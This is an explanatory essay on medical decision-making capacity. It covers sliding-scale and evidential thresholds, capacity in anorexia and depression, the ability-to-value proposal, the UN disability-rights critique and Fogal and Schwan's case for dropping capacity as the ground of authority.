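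This view may also explain why someone would demand more proof for assisted dying than for withdrawing a ventilator, although the patient dies in both cases. Doctors who override a patient's refusal of a ventilator have to keep treating her against her will, while doctors who turn down a request for lethal drugs only withhold something. If H is 16, and W is 4 for the ventilator and 1 for the drugs, the required probability is 0.8 for withdrawing the ventilator and 0.94 for providing the drugs. Someone who thinks leaving a person in unbearable suffering is just as wrong as treating her by force will give W the same value for both and ask for the same proof.

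The assessor's values are a particular danger with a sliding scale. Kupsch and colleagues cite studies suggesting that clinicians' attitudes to assisted suicide may influence how much capacity they require. A doctor who considers every suicide a catastrophe can set an impossible standard and believe he is applying the test correctly. He can still be biased with a fixed threshold, but a second assessor has a better chance of noticing because both are supposed to apply the same standard.

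Even a fair-minded assessor would struggle to obtain the proof that the evidential view requires, because the existing tools for assessing capacity were designed for patients choosing among treatments, and some countries allow people who are not ill to request assisted suicide.

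## Are the four abilities enough?

Critics of the four abilities doubt the threshold debate's assumption that assessors are measuring the right abilities. They point to patients who know the facts and reason clearly, but whose illness seems to have changed what they feel or care about.

### Ten women who passed

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa about their illness, why they wanted to lose so much weight, and what might lead them to refuse treatment. They also gave them the MacCAT-T, the standard interview for scoring the four abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the women scored about as well as healthy people. They generally understood what anorexia could do to them, and Grisso and Appelbaum note in *Appreciating anorexia* (2006) that they usually did not deny having a disorder. Yet most meant to go on losing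 weight, and they said thinness mattered more than family, friends, work or life itself. One said of dying, "I really didn't want to, it's just I wanted to lose weight."

Many people feel sure that a woman who would starve to death to be thin is not really making her own decision. If they are right, the test missed something important. But ten is a small number, and women with anorexia can fail the test. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 adult women with anorexia in which clinicians judged that 24 had diminished capacity, while the MacCAT-T put 25 in that group. (The similar totals don't show that both methods picked out the same women.)

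*First, do no harm* argues that patients with anorexia can often list the risks but fail to appreciate how the information applies to them. This is true of a dangerously underweight woman who insists she is in no danger, but much less clearly true of one who agrees that she may die this year and says she would rather die than gain weight. The second woman accepts the facts, so if she lacks capacity, it must be for a reason that the thin reading of appreciation leaves out.

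### Severe depression

Depression raises the same problem less obviously, because a depressed patient's reasons for refusing treatment often sound sensible. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, describe John Smith, who had severe depression and a progressive but treatable respiratory failure. He refused medical treatment, and no one tried to treat his depression before he died.

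Hindmarch and colleagues' systematic review covered 17 publications up to February 2012. Writers who worked from individual cases mostly thought that depression damages appreciation, because a patient may be able to repeat a good prognosis but not imagine a future in which she is better. Test scores show less of this damage. One study tested 40 severely depressed inpatients who were candidates for electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a brief seizure. None scored below the midpoint for appreciation, though the 11 with psychotic symptoms did worse than the others. In a separate study of 96 inpatients referred for the same therapy, doctors judged that about 22% could not consent to it. Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the test measures appreciation badly.

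They may be right, but the doctors' opinions are not a reliable standard either. In another study, doctors relying on their own experience found only one of 35 depressed inpatients unable to consent, while 3% to 20% scored as impaired on the MacCAT-T, depending on the cutoff. In a later study, clinicians who used the MacCAT-T to structure their judgement concluded that 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity. Patients with more severely depressed mood were more likely to lack it.

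The test may work less well in depression because American courts developed the idea of appreciation largely in cases about antipsychotic drugs, where the patients were deluded or denied being ill. A depressed patient may know that she is depressed. The scoring rules for the MacCAT-T are meant to allow for this. A patient who says "nothing works on people like me", against all her doctors' evidence, may score zero if severe depression strongly influences her denial that treatment could help, even if she has no delusions.

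Suppose instead that she agrees she would probably recover, but says she doesn't care. The philosopher Carl Elliott argues that nobody can hold a person accountable for a choice if depression has left her without even minimal concern for her own welfare. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this lack of concern differs from low self-esteem, which is common and does not automatically remove capacity. Their reply is fair for mild cases, but it doesn't help with a patient who used to love her life and now doesn't care whether she loses it.

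A doctor can sometimes avoid the question by waiting for the patient to regain capacity, and usually should if the decision can be delayed a month. A month after admission, patients with depression were more likely to have regained capacity than patients with schizophrenia and related disorders.

### Should emotion count?

The philosopher Louis Charland asked in the title of a 1998 article whether Mr Spock, the coldly logical officer in *Star Trek*, was mentally competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a creature without feelings would care about nothing and so have no basis for making decisions. This would explain what is wrong with a patient who is too depressed to care whether she lives.

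Most of the hard cases, though, involve too much feeling. Culver and Gert's depressed patient is so afraid of electroconvulsive therapy that she would rather die than have it again. The fear may stop her from thinking about anything else, or it may be a considered response to a treatment that she, unlike most of her advisers, has been through. An instruction to take emotion into account does not help an assessor decide which. If he thinks she should have the treatment, he will probably conclude that fear is distorting her judgement.

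Such an instruction could also take authority away from people who decide well. Mackenzie and Watts have raised this worry about autistic people and others whose emotional responses differ from the norm. An autistic man might explain why he is refusing chemotherapy in a flat voice, with no visible distress, and still have thought about it carefully.

Charland, Hope, Tan and Stewart later suggested that anorexia is a "passion". In *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion*, Charland defines a passion as a long-term emotional syndrome, centred on a fixed idea, that organises a person's life in pursuit of a goal. This definition fits the ten women well, but it also fits some nuns and many Olympic rowers, so having a passion can't be enough to show that someone is unable to decide.

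Jodi Halpern's proposal is more useful because it gives the assessor something to check. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) describes her example of Ms G, who refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. Halpern thinks an extreme emotion can fix a belief about the future so firmly that evidence no longer affects it. An assessor could tell Ms G about people who rebuilt their lives after a divorce and see whether she can consider the possibility. Berg and colleagues' interviewers tested rigid beliefs in a similar way, so this test can be part of appreciation without adding a fifth ability. It needs the same exception for religion, since a Christian Scientist's belief about healing may be just as firm.

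### Values that come from an illness

Tan and colleagues instead explained their interview findings by calling the women's values "pathological", meaning that the mental disorder itself had caused them. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood also ranks something above survival, but not because of a disorder. On this view, an assessor can respect the Witness's refusal and still override a woman who is starving herself.

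The proposal matches most people's reaction to the two cases and the views of many psychiatrists. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents agreed that a patient's anorexia almost certainly compromised her competence to refuse treatment, even though she could understand the risks intellectually.

But where a value came from does not settle whether a person can decide. A man who nearly dies of a brain haemorrhage may come to care more about his grandchildren and less about his career. His illness caused the change, but nobody would take away his right to decide because of it. Tan and colleagues would have to explain how a value caused by illness impairs decision-making, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that they have not yet done so.

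The entry also describes the explanation as circular. Psychiatrists define anorexia partly by an intense desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire comes close to saying that the desire causes itself. Evidence about starvation might avoid this problem. If a woman's priorities regularly changed back once she had regained some weight, that would suggest that malnutrition had been affecting her thinking, whatever her doctors called the illness. It would not establish whether she had been unable to decide before then.

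In practice, every patient with anorexia could lose authority over her treatment, since they all have the value in question. *How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019) accuses one court of this kind of circular reasoning. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) describes a similar reaction from a member of the public who observed a hearing about a woman called Pam. Pam had argued her case eloquently, and the observer wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever be found to have capacity. The article's reply is that anorexia can intrude profoundly on thoughts about food and weight while leaving thoughts about other things, such as money, relatively intact. That is a good reason not to treat Pam as incapable in general, but it does not answer the observer, who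 was asking about treatment decisions.

English judges have usually relied on a lack of control instead. According to *Problems of Control*, one court found that a patient's illness created "a compulsion to refuse treatment", and another that a woman's fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts". This is a better approach because two women with the same diagnosis may not both be under a compulsion, so a court can judge each one individually.

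### Are the values her own?

An authenticity test assesses whether the values behind a decision are the patient's own. The psychiatrist Scott Kim defended a mild version in 2016, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two questions. Is the patient acting out of character? If so, did the new values appear with a mental disorder, or after an event connected with one? A woman who stopped taking her antidepressants three weeks ago and started wanting to die would raise suspicion on both counts.

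This works best for someone with a long, well-documented life before the illness. Abraham Rudnick has suggested asking people who have recovered from depression how they would want doctors to treat them if it came back, then comparing their answers with what they say during the next episode. The woman who fears electroconvulsive therapy has such a history, since she once agreed to it and it helped. But this does not settle her case, because she may have learned from that experience that she never wants it again.

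People do change their minds, sometimes because of what illness has taught them. A man who always said he would fight to the end may, after two years on dialysis, refuse a third year. A recent religious convert also acts out of character by the standards of her earlier life. Kim recognized the danger of mistaking such changes for incapacity. He advised great caution and did not treat inauthentic values as enough by themselves to establish incapacity. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins objects that assessors this cautious would still have to accept many refusals from patients who seem to lack capacity.

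Authenticity is least helpful for anorexia, the illness that inspired much of the debate. Anorexia often begins before a person has settled adult values to compare with the new ones. Many young women with anorexia also regard it as part of who they are. An assessor who calls their values inauthentic has to claim to know who they are better than they do.

### The ability to value

Kim's later paper with Harcarik and Millum mostly avoids asking which values are authentic. It asks whether the patient can use the values she has. Harcarik and colleagues divide this ability into four parts, and give an example of what can go wrong with each:

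- Having values. A severely depressed patient refuses treatment only because doing nothing is easier, and does not care what happens either way.
- Having access to them. A patient wants treatment and knows why she should accept it, but a terror of needles drives everything else from her mind.
- Reasoning with them. A man with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior cardiologist visits, and refuses whenever a junior one comes to fetch him.
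- Acting on the result. A patient with an addiction decides not to use a drug and then gives in to the impulse.

An impairment of this kind removes capacity only if it is substantial and results from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. Most people with addictions who give in to an impulse still count as able to decide. The dysfunction requirement is meant to protect people whose values merely seem odd to the assessor, such as an elderly monk who is content to live or die and leaves the choice to his doctors.

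Harcarik and colleagues want assessors to explore the ability to value when a patient's understanding and reasoning seem intact but some dysfunction still appears to influence her decision, rather than tick it off on a checklist. An assessor might ask what matters to her about the choice, what she thinks she ought to do, and whether she feels able to do it. He should ask again on another day, because it is evidence if her answer depends on who is in the room.

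These questions help explain some of the interviews about anorexia. One patient described longing, in hospital, to eat a bowl of melon her mother had brought, until her hands shook and she wanted to throw it across the room. She had decided to eat but could not. Doctors who feed a patient like this are arguably carrying out her own decision, which is a far better justification than disapproving of her values. Another patient said that one part of her asked for help while the other screamed at her to run, and she could not settle the conflict.

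The account also protects some very unusual choices. Harcarik and colleagues discuss a man who experiences a healthy limb as alien and wants a surgeon to remove it. His condition is pathological, but he can say what he values, compare a future with the limb to one without it, and act on his conclusion. They see no impairment in his ability to value.

Whether the woman who fears electroconvulsive therapy is using her values depends on what she says. If she tells her doctor "I know I should have it, and I'd thank you afterwards, but I can't face it", fear is keeping her from acting on values she still holds. If she says "I know it works, and I would still rather die than go through it again", she may be using her values, unless depression has made the rest of her life so meaningless to her that nothing in it can outweigh the fear. To find out, the assessor would need to ask what she used to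 live for and whether any of it still matters to her.

Even then, requiring the ability to value won't disqualify everyone whom Tan's supporters would want to protect. A woman who steadily puts thinness first, feels no conflict and acts accordingly may have all four parts of that ability. Harcarik and colleagues accept that no blanket judgement about anorexia is possible. Tony Hope and colleagues give a reason to question such a woman further before believing her. They think that some patients know they are dangerously thin but still feel fat, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. If a doctor presses such a patient to justify a refusal that comes from this feeling, she may say that she prefers death to gaining weight, though she may never have held that preference before the doctor asked.

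Appelbaum has argued that anyone who wants to add to the four abilities should first show that the new criterion identifies the right people and no others, and that different assessors get the same result when they use it. Harcarik and colleagues admit that they have no such data. This is a serious gap, given how often doctors already disagree about capacity. Requiring dysfunction also does little to protect someone who already has a diagnosis. An assessor who finds an autistic man's priorities baffling could easily attribute them to an impaired ability to value. For now, the ability to value seems more useful as a guide to what to ask than as a separate ground for taking away a patient's authority.

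### Judging the choice itself

All of these proposals are meant to avoid judging the patient's choice. Culver and Gert would judge it directly, by the standards of most reasonable people. Their test would override the woman who fears electroconvulsive therapy whatever reasons she gave, and it would override all ten women in Tan's study if they refused life-saving treatment.

In Hawkins's more careful version, a patient may lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. A healthy Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood would pass this test because she has no such condition, but one with severe depression might fail it, even if she had refused blood all her life.

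Psychiatrists may already think in a similar way. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* (Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with eight psychiatrists in the Stockholm area. The psychiatrists tended to regard psychiatric patients who made unwise treatment decisions as incapable, but physically ill patients who did so as imprudent but capable. One took a delusional patient's request for medication as a sign of capacity. Eight interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and Swedish law allows involuntary psychiatric treatment without a finding of incapacity. Still, the interviews illustrate how judging capacity by whether a choice is harmful could let psychiatric patients accept treatment but not refuse it.

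### A refusal for the sake of sparkle

In 2015 a court in London had to decide whether a woman known as C could refuse dialysis. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, MacDonald (2015) wrote that C's life revolved around looks, men, money and what she called "sparkle". She had married four times. When she had breast cancer, she refused a medicine because it made her fat, and nobody seems to have questioned her capacity. Then she lost her long-term partner, her business and her home. In September she took sixty paracetamol tablets with champagne on a beach. She survived, but her kidneys failed.

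One of C's doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85% to 95%, though he thought recovery unlikely if it took more than three months. She refused further dialysis. She was in pain and exhausted, she feared needing dialysis for life, and she did not want to be poor, old or ugly. Two psychiatrists concluded that she could not use or weigh the information about her prognosis. They thought she had closed her mind to any future in which she recovered, probably because of a personality disorder.

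MacDonald disagreed, mainly because of what C had said to other people. She told one psychiatrist that she had only "a tiny sliver of hope", but on the same day she told another, "I know that I could get better". Her daughter said that C's answers depended on whether she thought a professional was on her side. A week earlier, a doctor had told C that she could be out with a drink in her hand by Christmas. She agreed to try treatment, thought about it, and changed her mind. Her medical records also showed that the staff had been less consistently optimistic than the psychiatrists supposed. On one occasion she seemed to dismiss her good prognosis, but the day before, a doctor had told her only that there was a "possibility" she might get better.

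The judgment depends on the difference between being unable to weigh a fact and choosing to give it no weight. C knew that she might recover, but recovery without her old life was worth nothing to her. Her daughters found this hard to accept but entirely in character. MacDonald did not require her values to match her past, but her history helped explain why a good prognosis did not change her mind.

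The law also required that any inability to decide be caused by a disturbance of C's mind. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), a summary by a group of barristers, quotes MacDonald's comment that he would have had difficulty finding this causal link. The evidence did not clearly distinguish a personality disorder from "a strong willed, stubborn individual". C died before MacDonald published his reasons.

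A woman with anorexia might also claim to know that she will die and to give the fact no weight. The difference between her and C, if there is one, is whether they could have given it weight. C had accepted dialysis for weeks, and once changed her mind in its favour after an hour's conversation about her chances, which was good evidence that she could respond to reasons. If a patient never responds to reasons, or says that she wants to eat and can't, an assessor has better grounds for thinking that she is unable to decide.

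### Refusing without comparing every option

The critics so far have mostly wanted to require more of patients, but Mark Navin, Abram Brummett and Jason Wasserman argue in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions* (2022) that the standard test sometimes requires too much. The test requires a patient to compare all the options, which Navin and his colleagues call comparative capacity. They think two other kinds of capacity may still give a patient who cannot do this the authority to refuse treatment.

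A patient has burdens-based capacity if she has an overriding objection to at least one burden of every treatment on offer. For example, a woman with dementia may be unable to compare two kinds of chemotherapy, but she doesn't need to if both require long hospital stays and she cannot bear to be away from home. A patient has goals-based capacity if treatment is incompatible with a goal that overrides everything else, such as a dying man's wish to spend his last weeks at home.

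This idea is attractive because many people with no impairment refuse treatment in this way. It also conflicts with the sliding scale, since it can make a dangerous refusal easier to justify than a choice between treatments. But the patient still has to understand a good deal. If the woman with dementia doesn't know that she will die without chemotherapy, nobody can tell whether her objection to hospital would override her wish to live. Miss Northern, who denied that her feet were gangrenous, would not qualify, because she wanted to live and had no goal that mattered more to her.

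Anorexia is harder for this view to handle. A woman who puts thinness above life has an overriding goal that is incompatible with treatment, and the woman who fears electroconvulsive therapy has an overriding objection to one of its burdens. If assessors took the goal and the objection at face value, both women would have the authority to refuse. Assessors would therefore still have to find out whether the goal or objection expresses what the patient values or a compulsion she would like to be rid of.

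## Should a test of ability decide who has authority?

Critics of the four abilities disagree about what doctors should test, but most agree that a patient who fails a good enough test should lose authority over the decision. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected that assumption in *General comment No. 1* (2014), which holds that nobody should lose the legal power to decide because of poor decision-making skills. Fogal and Schwan, who want to abandon the concept of capacity, would still let doctors overrule some patients, but they think a finding of incapacity hides the real grounds for doing so.

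### The disability-rights objection

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives people with disabilities the same legal capacity as everyone else for every kind of decision. Legal capacity is a status in law, whereas the capacity that doctors assess is a mental ability. Someone with legal capacity can both hold rights and use them in ways the law recognises. Some countries have let people with disabilities own property but have not always honoured their decisions to buy or sell it.

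The Committee thinks most governments have misunderstood the article. They still remove legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because a decision has bad consequences, or because a person's decision-making skills seem poor. Defenders of the four abilities also reject the first two grounds, but the Committee rejects all three. The Committee describes the skills test as checking whether a person can understand a decision's nature and consequences or can "use or weigh" the relevant information, which is close to the wording of England's Mental Capacity Act.

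Its first reason is that governments apply such tests in a way that discriminates against people with disabilities. The second is that assessors presume to know how someone's mind works, then deny her a basic right if she fails the test.

The charge of discrimination has some force. If a woman with a learning disability turns down heart surgery on her astrologer's advice, doctors will probably assess her capacity, but they probably wouldn't assess a businessman without a disability who gave the same reason. The Committee would still object if everyone took the same test, because most of those who failed would have disabilities, and it opposes rules that discriminate in effect as well as in purpose.

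The objection that capacity can't be judged accurately is only partly right. The physicians in Marson's study agreed on whether patients with mild Alzheimer's disease had capacity barely more often than chance, but many of those patients were near the threshold. It is obvious that a patient in a coma can't choose an operation, even though nobody can observe her mind directly.

The Committee wants governments to replace tests with supported decision-making, which helps a person make and express her own decision. She might choose a friend to go through the options with her, ask for information in simpler language, or communicate in a way that very few people understand. She can also write instructions in advance, and she, rather than an assessor, should specify when they take effect. She may refuse all help. If nobody can work out what she wants after significant efforts, others should act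 on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, rather than their own view of her best interests.

This would mean that no surrogate could consent to treatment for a person with a disability, and that psychiatrists could not treat anyone by force, even in a crisis. A country that offered support but kept guardianship as a fallback would still be in breach. The World Health Organization has moved in the same direction. Its 2006 guidance accepted substitute decisions for people whom assessors found unable to decide, while its 2023 guidance presumes that everyone has legal capacity, according to *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation*.

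### When support is not enough

Some patients cannot decide however much support they get. For example, a man may arrive unconscious after a car crash, with only minutes for surgeons to choose whether to remove his spleen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that pretending such people can decide for themselves does them no favour.

The Committee would want the surgeons to act on the best interpretation of the patient's will. That is sensible, but whoever interprets his will decides what happens to him. If his wife does it, she is in effect a surrogate. The Committee defines substitute decision-making partly by its reliance on "objective" best interests, so a wife who follows her husband's own values may not count as a substitute decision-maker. In that case, the dispute is mostly about how surrogates should decide, and the Committee has a good case that they should start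 from what the patient wants.

*Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* (Schwan, 2021) distinguishes two things that respect for autonomy can mean. One is concern for authenticity, or whether a choice fits the person's own commitments. The other is concern for sovereignty, or whether the person gets to decide. The man's wife can protect his authenticity while he is unconscious, but nobody can give him sovereignty until he wakes up.

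Delirium is harder for the Committee to deal with because a delirious patient does express a will. A woman might agree on Monday to antibiotics through a drip, then become delirious from her infection by Tuesday night, pull out the drip and shout that the nurses are poisoning her. The Committee says that everyone has legal capacity, regardless of their decision-making skills, and wants doctors to respect people's decisions even in a crisis.

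If the nurses obey her, she may die because of a belief she would no longer hold by Thursday. If they treat Monday's consent as her real will, they need a reason to prefer it to Tuesday's refusal, and the only good reason is that on Tuesday she can't understand what is happening. But that is a judgement about her abilities, which the Committee wanted to abolish as a basis for authority. Her case seems enough to show that medicine needs such judgements, though it doesn't justify a guardianship that outlasts the delirium.

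### The hidden decision-maker

Support can also go wrong when the patient is awake and calm. For example, a woman with moderate dementia might have a son who comes to every appointment, explains her options and relays her answers. He thinks the operation her surgeon offered is a mistake, so he dwells on the risks. She says no, and the surgeon records her refusal. Her son quite possibly made the decision without either of them noticing.

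The Committee foresaw this danger and wants safeguards against undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. It also wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who departs from the person's will. But this son is gentle and sincere, so he would show none of these signs. At least one American state makes supporters sign a promise not to make decisions for the other person, and he could sign it in good faith. An outsider could challenge him only by showing that his mother wants something else, and he may be the only person who can understand what she says.

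If he were openly her surrogate, the record would show that he had decided, and the surgeon could ask him to justify the decision by her values. Calling the decision hers removes that check.

The surgeon can reduce the risk by seeing her without her son, asking a nurse to explain the benefits of the operation, and checking whether her answer stays the same. If she just agrees with whoever spoke last, whether that was her son, a doctor or an AI system, the decision isn't hers. This still tests her ability, but it tests what she can do with help, which is fairer than testing what she can do alone.

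### What legislatures have done

Legislatures in Ireland and some American states have kept capacity tests but added legal support for people making decisions. Under Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making Acts, which came into force in 2023, a person can appoint an assistant to help her decide or a co-decision-maker to decide jointly with her. A court can still appoint a representative to decide for someone who lacks capacity.

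The country's new Decision Support Service has registered over 7,000 arrangements, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes independent report*. More than 5,000 are enduring powers of attorney, in which people choose who will decide for them if they lose capacity, and over 2,000 are court orders appointing representatives. These two types appear to make up nearly all of the total, which would leave very few arrangements that help people make their own decisions now. In 2024 the service registered twice as many powers of attorney (1,413) as representation orders (705), according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Foley and Minister of State Naughton welcome the 2024 annual report*.

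The register doesn't record informal help from friends, so the figures understate how much support people get. They also count paperwork and don't measure the outcome that matters, which is whether people understood their choices better or more often got what they wanted.

In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission's 2023 model act includes support in its definition of capacity. A patient has capacity if she is willing and able to communicate a decision, with support if she needs it, and understands the decision's nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. Support includes help with understanding, so a man with a brain injury can have capacity even if he understands his doctor's explanation only after his sister has gone through it with him.

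The word "willing" seems to be a mistake. Read literally, it means that a patient lacks capacity if she understands everything but won't tell the staff what she has decided. Appelbaum and Grisso called that conclusion clearly wrong.

The Act keeps a test of ability, so it would not satisfy the UN Committee, but it makes a finding of incapacity easier to contest and quicker to expire. The assessor cannot rely on a diagnosis alone, and must examine the patient in her current condition and record the cause, extent and probable duration of her incapacity. If she lacked capacity because an infection made her delirious, the presumption of capacity returns when the infection clears.

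Staff must tell the patient about the finding that she lacks capacity, and she can object in speech, in writing or by any act that makes her objection clear. If she objects, they must treat her as having capacity until a second professional or a court confirms the finding, unless she needs urgent treatment. A second professional's opinion isn't enough if she is asking for life-sustaining treatment that staff want to withhold or withdraw. That seems right, because a mistake would be fatal and she has said she wants to live.

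*Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reports that Delaware was the first state to enact the new model and Utah the second. The Utah Code's *Capacity* provision, in force since January 2026, repeats the Commission's wording on support. Oklahoma's version became law in 2026, according to *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026). Other states have passed separate laws on support. *State Supported Decision Making Laws and Court Decisions* notes that Arizona, for example, recognises support as an aid meant to prevent discrimination in access to organ transplants.

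### The case for dropping capacity

Fogal and Schwan have no objection to assessing patients' abilities. They object to turning the result into a verdict that is supposed to settle who decides. On the standard approach, as they describe it, a patient has capacity if her four abilities are good enough for the decision she faces, in her circumstances and at that level of risk. They include the sliding scale because most theorists seem to favour it and the American Psychiatric Association's guidance endorses it. Capacity then justifies authority in two steps:

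1. If a patient has capacity, respecting her autonomy means doing as she decides.
2. If respecting her autonomy means doing as she decides, others ought to do so, even when her choice is bad for her.

They invent two patients, Hansel and Gretel, to show what is wrong with this. Both are 40, with a history of moderate paranoia and mania, and both have had sepsis from an infected big toe. Antibiotics have cleared the sepsis, but their doctors recommend amputating the toe as the only way to be sure of clearing the infection. Both refuse. They dislike the idea of amputation, don't believe it is necessary, and distrust the doctors, partly because of their paranoia. Their abilities are identical and their decisions equally complex. But Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat it in Gretel.

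Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should accept Gretel's refusal but not Hansel's. A sliding scale gives the same result, because under it she has capacity and he lacks it. Fogal and Schwan make three objections to this explanation.

**People with equal autonomy can differ in capacity.** Autonomy is roughly the ability to act on one's own beliefs and values, and Hansel has as much of it as Gretel. Danger can affect autonomy indirectly, as when a poker player compulsively folds whenever the bets are high, but it has not affected Hansel in this way.

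**The approach is paternalistic, although it is meant to rule paternalism out.** Under it, nobody may override an autonomous choice for the patient's own good. But if Gretel's choice is autonomous enough to deserve respect, so is Hansel's, and his is overridden for his own good. If his choice isn't autonomous enough, neither is hers, and it is unclear why she may refuse an amputation that would be good for her too.

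**Capacity cannot justify authority.** An assessor using a sliding scale has to weigh Hansel's abilities against the danger before deciding whether Hansel has capacity. The assessor's finding is therefore already a conclusion about who should decide, so it can't also be a reason for that conclusion.

A fixed threshold would let either both Hansel and Gretel refuse or neither of them. If both could refuse, he would probably die. If neither could, he would be protected, but she would lose authority over a much less dangerous choice.

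Fogal and Schwan propose instead to measure autonomy separately from deciding who has authority. An assessor would first score how autonomous the patient's decision was, on a validated scale that ignored risk. Clinicians would then weigh that score along with how well each treatment fits her values, how it would affect her welfare, the harm of imposing it, and fairness. If her score were above a certain level, which most adults could reach, she would have authority whatever the risk. Fogal and Schwan have set out these requirements but have not built the scale.

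### Hansel under both procedures

Suppose a psychiatrist finds that Hansel can state his choice and repeat what the doctors told him, but that paranoia contributes to his disbelief. Under the standard approach, that level of capacity would be enough for a minor decision. But because refusing would probably kill him, the psychiatrist sets a higher threshold and writes that Hansel lacks the capacity to refuse. A surrogate consents to the operation.

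Under Fogal and Schwan's procedure, the same findings give Hansel a middling score for autonomy. The team accepts that his refusal deserves some weight and that amputating his toe by force would harm him. They overrule him because they conclude that his life matters more, and they record this as their reason.

Hansel loses his toe either way, but the recorded reasons have different consequences. If a new antibiotic made a second infection treatable, the team would no longer have a reason to overrule him. But a note that he "lacks capacity" might stay in his records when he changes wards, and the next doctor couldn't tell from it how close the decision had been.

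### Replies

Nobody seems to have published a full rebuttal. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, names the UN Convention and Fogal and Schwan as challenges to capacity's role, but sets them aside for brevity. His defence of the evidential view, which keeps the threshold fixed, is a partial answer.

Suppose Hansel and Gretel each refuse treatment, and the staff think there is a 60% chance that each has capacity. The staff rate the wrong of overriding a capable patient at 4, and the harm of a bad choice at 16 for Hansel and 1 for Gretel. They should then honour Hansel's refusal only if the chance that he has capacity is above 80%, and Gretel's only if hers is above 20%. So they overrule him and not her, without claiming that danger made him less autonomous.

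This works only while the staff are unsure. If they knew that both patients were just above the threshold, Hansel could refuse treatment and would probably die. If both were just below it, Gretel would lose the authority to decide but could still keep her toe. A surrogate could reasonably conclude that forcing surgery on her would be worse than treating another infection, much as Mr Justice Jackson refused to authorise Mr B's amputation. That makes the argument against a fixed threshold much weaker. Still, Fogal and Schwan could fairly say that Gretel deserves more than keeping her toe by someone else's permission.

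The earlier *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* suggests instead that competence doesn't need to track autonomy if it matters because it protects people from interference. But on this account the threshold for competence still rises with risk. The circularity therefore remains, because the assessor has to weigh the danger before granting the right.

A milder change to the standard account is to recognise several kinds of capacity, as Navin and colleagues do for patients with an overriding goal or objection. Fogal and Schwan (2022), in *Authority, Autonomy, and Capacity*, agreed that the standard account misses an important range of such cases. They later called the proposal conservative because each kind of capacity is still a yes-or-no status that determines who decides.

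Their own proposal has practical weaknesses. It needs a single score for autonomy, although the designers of the MacCAT-T had good reason not to combine its four scores. There is also no common unit for weighing a middling score against a life, so each team would choose its own weights.

A patient like Mrs Candura, who was sometimes confused but understood her choice, might suffer most under the new procedure. The judges protected her by asking only whether she was able to decide. The new procedure could have allowed her doctors to amputate her leg even if they agreed that her refusal was fairly autonomous.

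Fogal and Schwan confine their argument to ethics and suspect the law could adapt. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* finds that even a milder reform, which would accept a patient's current wishes if they matched her earlier values, would require new legislation in 32 American jurisdictions.

### One threshold, several jobs

The UN Committee would have the staff offer Hansel support, perhaps from someone he trusts, and then accept his decision if he still refused amputation, whereas Fogal and Schwan would have them amputate despite his refusal.

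| Approach | Hansel's refusal stands? | Gretel's refusal stands? | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale | No | Yes | He lacks capacity and she has it |
| Evidential view, 60% chance of capacity | No | Yes | The evidence is too weak for a choice that could kill him |
| Fogal and Schwan | No | Yes | Both refusals carry weight, but his life outweighs his |
| UN Committee | Yes | Yes | Each of them has the right to decide, with support |

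They nevertheless both object to hospitals using a single yes-or-no finding of capacity to describe a patient's mind, settle who decides, and justify overruling her. The Committee denies that any description of her mind could settle who decides. Fogal and Schwan think such a description can help, but only when combined with an open judgement about what is at stake.

A hospital needs to know who has the final say, and the delirious woman's case shows that the answer must sometimes depend on ability, so it makes sense to keep a threshold. But when a patient falls below it, staff should still try to help her decide, and if they overrule her, they should explain why. Hansel's refusal rests partly on distrust, and an afternoon with someone he trusts might change his mind, so that nobody would have to overrule him.

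## Why may a patient overrule a more competent adviser?

Mrs Candura was allowed to refuse the amputation because she understood that refusing meant choosing death. Her surgeons understood that too, and they knew far more about gangrene. In most of life, people give a job to whoever does it best. For example, understanding that a bad landing would kill her doesn't entitle an airline passenger to land the plane.

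The usual explanations for treating patients differently are that a patient knows her own aims, that the body is hers, that adults are equals once they can run their own lives, and that a stricter test would disqualify too many people and invite abuse. Each alone explains only part of the patient's authority.

### Knowing her own aims

A surgeon can tell a patient how many people survive an amputation, but only the patient knows how bad living in a nursing home would be for her. A good decision requires both kinds of knowledge, and the surgeon can usually explain the survival rate more easily than the patient can explain her life.

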